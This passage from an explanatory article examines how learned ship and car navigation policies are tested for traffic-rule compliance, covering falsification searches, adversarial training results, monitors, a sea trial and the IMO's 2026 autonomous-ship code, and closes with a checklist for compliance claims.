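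The score a search optimises matters more than the search method. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier search by He and colleagues, which minimised the distance to a collision. Such a search finds near misses, but a ship can break the crossing rule while still kilometres from the other ship. A search whose score is based on the rule itself can find those violations too.

### Scoring the "if" and the "then" separately

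Ordinary robustness is a poor score for this search. It keeps only the larger of a rule's "if" and "then" margins, so it doesn't show which of the two the search is reducing.

An invented example shows the problem, with margins in seconds as in Müller and colleagues' scaling. Their ship turns at up to 0.015 radians per second, so the required 20° turn takes at least 23 seconds, and a ship that doesn't turn has a margin of −23 seconds on that part of the rule.

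| Scenario | Margin by which "if" is false | Margin of "then" | Ordinary robustness | Separate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No encounter, ego vessel goes straight | 15 | −23 | 15 | 1,015 |
| Almost an encounter, ego vessel happens to turn right | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1,002 |
| Encounter, ego vessel gives way | −5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Encounter, ego vessel goes straight | −5 | −23 | −5 | −23 |

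The search looks for scenarios with low scores. Among the three lawful scenarios, ordinary robustness favours the first, where the rule doesn't apply and the ships are furthest from an encounter. It also gives the second and third the same score, although only the third tests the policy.

The separate score uses the input and output robustness of interface-aware STL. While the rule doesn't apply, the program minimises the input robustness plus a large constant (1,000 in this example). This drives the other ship towards an encounter. Once the rule applies, the program drops the constant and minimises the output robustness, so it searches for an encounter that the policy handles badly. In the last scenario, the separate score also reflects the ship's actual failure, as it never turned.

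### Training on the violations

Müller and colleagues used the search to improve the policy as well as to test it. In each round of training, the program runs 16 searches against the current policy and adds the resulting scenarios to a pool that holds up to 1,024, replacing the oldest ones when the pool is full. PPO then trains the policy on scenarios drawn from the pool.

They trained one agent with each search method and a baseline without search, using ten random seeds and 20 million steps for each. The baseline trained on new random scenarios, in which the other ship's commands varied slightly at random. They tuned PPO's settings for the baseline over 90 runs and used the same settings for the other agents, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline.

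They then tested all the agents on 10,000 random scenarios:

| Random scenarios | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complied, counting all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Complied where a rule applied | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

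Where a rule applied, the baseline broke it about twice as often as the other agents. Across all scenarios, the four agents performed almost equally well because most of the compliance was vacuous, meaning that the rule never applied. The baseline's output robustness was also lower on average, and the difference was statistically significant for each search method (p-values of about 0.001 or less). Many of the violations had an output robustness near −20. Müller and colleagues attribute these to ships that carried on towards the goal without attempting a manoeuvre, which the baseline did more often.

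A second test used 10,000 scenarios from the pools that the searches had built up during training.

| Falsifying scenarios | Baseline | Agents trained with a search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complied, counting all scenarios | 57.6% | about 87% |
| A rule applied | 66.1% | 47% to 50% |
| Complied where a rule applied | 35.9% | 72% to 73% |

The baseline still reached the goal most often, but in only 30.6% of these scenarios, compared with 26% to 27% for the other agents. Its lead shrank from about 30 percentage points to 3 or 4.

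A neutral test would probably show a smaller gap in compliance. The scenarios came from the training pools of the agents that did well, so those agents had already trained on some of them. A fairer test would run new searches against each finished policy, preferably with a method that its training didn't use and with more than 320 simulations per search.

### More encounters and fewer arrivals

In the random test, the agents trained with a search had more encounters than the baseline, even though all started from the same 10,000 scenarios. An encounter has to last 60 seconds before it counts, so a policy can affect whether a rule applies, for example by turning the ship away after 40 seconds.

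The rates "where a rule applied" therefore describe different sets of encounters. Across all scenarios, the baseline broke a rule in 4.3% and the other agents in 3.4% to 3.7%. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, which is about one percentage point. Training on violations clearly made the agents better at handling encounters, but it hardly reduced the number of violations per voyage. A tester should report both rates, since a policy could lower the first by seeking out easy encounters and the second by avoiding encounters. Müller and colleagues say an agent should do neither.

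The improvement came with a drop in arrivals, from 75% to about 45%. The time limit may explain part of the drop. The goal is about 10 km away on average, which takes 17 minutes at 10 m/s, the top of the rewarded speed range. That leaves three minutes for detours in a 20-minute scenario. An attempt also ends if the ships come within 1.8 km of each other. The published rates don't separate late ships from ships that came too close. The difference would matter a lot to an operator, who could tolerate a ferry arriving five minutes late but couldn't put one into service if it can't pass other traffic at a proper distance.

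These results don't guarantee that the agents will follow the rules. The improved agents still broke a rule in about one in ten of the random encounters where a rule applied, and in more than one in four of the falsifying ones. The test covered only the three duties to give way, not the stand-on vessel's duty to keep its course and speed. A search that finds no violation may also have been too short, since 320 simulations can try only a tiny fraction of the possible values for 160 numbers. Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard to the finished policy if it must always comply, as the verified ship learner does under its assumptions.

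They also argue that falsification becomes more worthwhile as policies improve, because violations become rarer in random scenarios while a search takes roughly the same effort. This holds only if searches keep finding violations, and fewer of them will as policies improve.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Recorded traffic contains behaviour that no developer thought to simulate, but few situations that test the rules. Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 critical encounters in a month of position reports from three areas. If a policy with no proof of compliance got through all 49 without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Testing ten versions of the policy on the same encounters doesn't lower that limit. Collecting the 299 encounters needed to show that the rate is below 1% would take about six months of reports at that pace.

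The recorded vehicles also don't react to the ego vehicle, so the replay itself can cause rule violations. Suppose a recorded ship gave way to the vessel that the ego vessel has replaced. If the ego vessel is 500 m further along, the recorded turn may point straight at it, forcing it to respond to a manoeuvre that no captain would have made. On a motorway, a recorded driver who closes up behind the ego vehicle may only be following the car it replaced. A tester has to examine such violations one by one or exclude them by a rule fixed before the test begins.

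Recordings include a human driver in the same situation, so the tester can run the same formulas on the trajectory of the person whom the policy replaced. This comparison is useful because people often break the rules, as most drivers did in Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway data. A policy that complied in 60% of those situations would break the rules less often than the human drivers, but it would still break them in the other 40%.

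Some tests on recorded traffic, such as the one that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran on their self-play policy, report collisions instead of rule violations.

### Monitors on the vehicle

A monitor evaluates the formulas on what the vehicle does, either offline, on a complete recording, or online, while the vehicle is moving. An online monitor needs a third verdict, "pending", besides "complied" and "violated", because many obligations are still open. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the time for the manoeuvre was 75 seconds instead of the 70 in the original rule, so the last deadline came 210 seconds after the start of an encounter, and a monitor may have to report "pending" until then.

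While the vehicle is in service, a monitor can't confirm an "always" rule. It can only count the encounters the vehicle has completed lawfully and report no violation so far.

Manas and colleagues describe several monitors for cars. One, by Yu and colleagues, continuously checks speed limits and the distances between vehicles, and can trigger emergency braking. It also keeps a log for use after an accident. For example, the log might show that the car crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 m to avoid an obstacle, an acceptable deviation. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their monitoring program is correct, so a programming error can't hide a violation. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to predict whether another driver is about to break a rule, using the robustness values of the formulas as input. On motorway data, it improved the prediction of events such as illegal lane changes.

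The most useful output of a monitor for a tester is a count, for each rule, of how often the "if" part was true and how often the vehicle then failed to comply. These counts come from real traffic, where other people react to the vehicle, so they avoid the main weakness of recordings.

A monitor that relies on the vehicle's own perception system will repeat that system's mistakes. Manas and colleagues note that small changes to an image can make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the monitor receives the same wrong label, it will check the car's speed and report that the car complied, even though it drove past the stop sign without stopping. Checking the log against a map or a separate camera would catch this error.

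### A trial at sea

Sim2Sea, the navigation policy that crossed real water on a 17-ton vessel, succeeded in its trial, but the trial left much open about whether it follows the rules. Cui and colleagues first compared it in simulation with two other learned policies and a conventional planner, on maps 2 km across with three fixed and three moving obstacles. One learned policy's reward included COLREGS, and the other's included velocity obstacles, which the planner also used.

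| Method | Reached the goal, coastline | Reached the goal, port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sim2Sea | 93% | 90% |
| COLREGS in the reward | 83% | 77% |
| Velocity obstacles in the reward | 77% | 47% |
| Velocity-obstacle planner | 70% | 67% |

Cui and colleagues trained each learner with three random seeds and ran ten tests per scenario, so the rates are rough. The moving obstacles followed fixed loops at constant speed and never gave way. Besides arrivals and travel time, the team counted how many of the 18 possible headings were unsafe at each step. For Sim2Sea, the average was 1.18 near the coastline and 0.70 in the port, the lowest of the four methods. This count measures how well a vessel avoids positions where many headings are unsafe, but not whether it passes other ships on the correct side.

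In the sea trial, the vessel kept a speed of 10 knots and the policy chose a new heading every second. Cui and colleagues report no collisions, but they don't say how many runs they did, how many times the vessel encountered real ships or how often it complied with COLREGS.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about compliance with traffic law, and the policy wasn't designed to follow COLREGS anyway. But the vessel kept time-stamped logs, and a tester could easily check logs like these against the formalised rules. Developers who hold sea trials could also report how many encounters of each type occurred and how the vessel handled them.

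### What regulators ask for

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026), so the small boats used in most experiments fall outside its main scope.

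IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) sets out an approval process with five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The applicant and the flag state's maritime authority agree on the criteria and a plan for checking them. The chapter on approval sets no minimum rate of compliance with COLREGS.

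Before a full-scale trial, the authority can issue a provisional certificate, limited to a certain period and area, if the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted the results of any simulations. The trial also needs extra layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For a learned policy, simulated tests are therefore a step towards a sea trial and don't replace it.

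Under the other provision, major modifications after approval call for a new survey. Such modifications may include software updates that affect the stability of a system. Retraining a policy would probably count as one, since a few more rounds of PPO can change its behaviour in any encounter. A developer who wants the ship to keep learning in service would then have to repeat the tests after each update.

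IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. In the meantime, governments are to collect experience with the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time to plan this in May and left it to its December 2026 session, along with a template for the data that governments should report. If the template included how often each COLREGS rule applied, the results of different ships would be much easier to compare.

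Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Because this standard allows for some violations, the evidence has to include a violation rate as well as a list of tests passed. Manas and colleagues report that agencies in the United States, such as the Federal Highway Administration, advocate standardised tests in which legal compliance is a key measure.

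Manas and colleagues also expect formal verification and certified monitors to become part of a car's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. A legal counterpart would be an argument that the car breaks the law only when it has a justification. Falsification would help make this argument because every violation it finds is a concrete case that the developer has to fix or justify.

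### A checklist for claims of compliance

1. Which rules did the developers test? Ask for the formulas, their parameter values and the rules they left out.
2. Which assumptions does the result need? Common ones are a single other ship, lawful behaviour by others, exact measurements and a vehicle that moves as its model predicts.
3. How often did each rule apply? Ask for the number of separate encounters, the compliance rate within them and the violations per voyage or kilometre.
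4. How many violations happened during training, and did any of them happen on public roads or waters?
5. How often did a shield or a person intervene, and how does the policy behave in a simulator without them?
6. What did compliance cost? Compare arrivals and travel times with those of an unrestricted policy in the same scenarios, and count late arrivals separately from failures.
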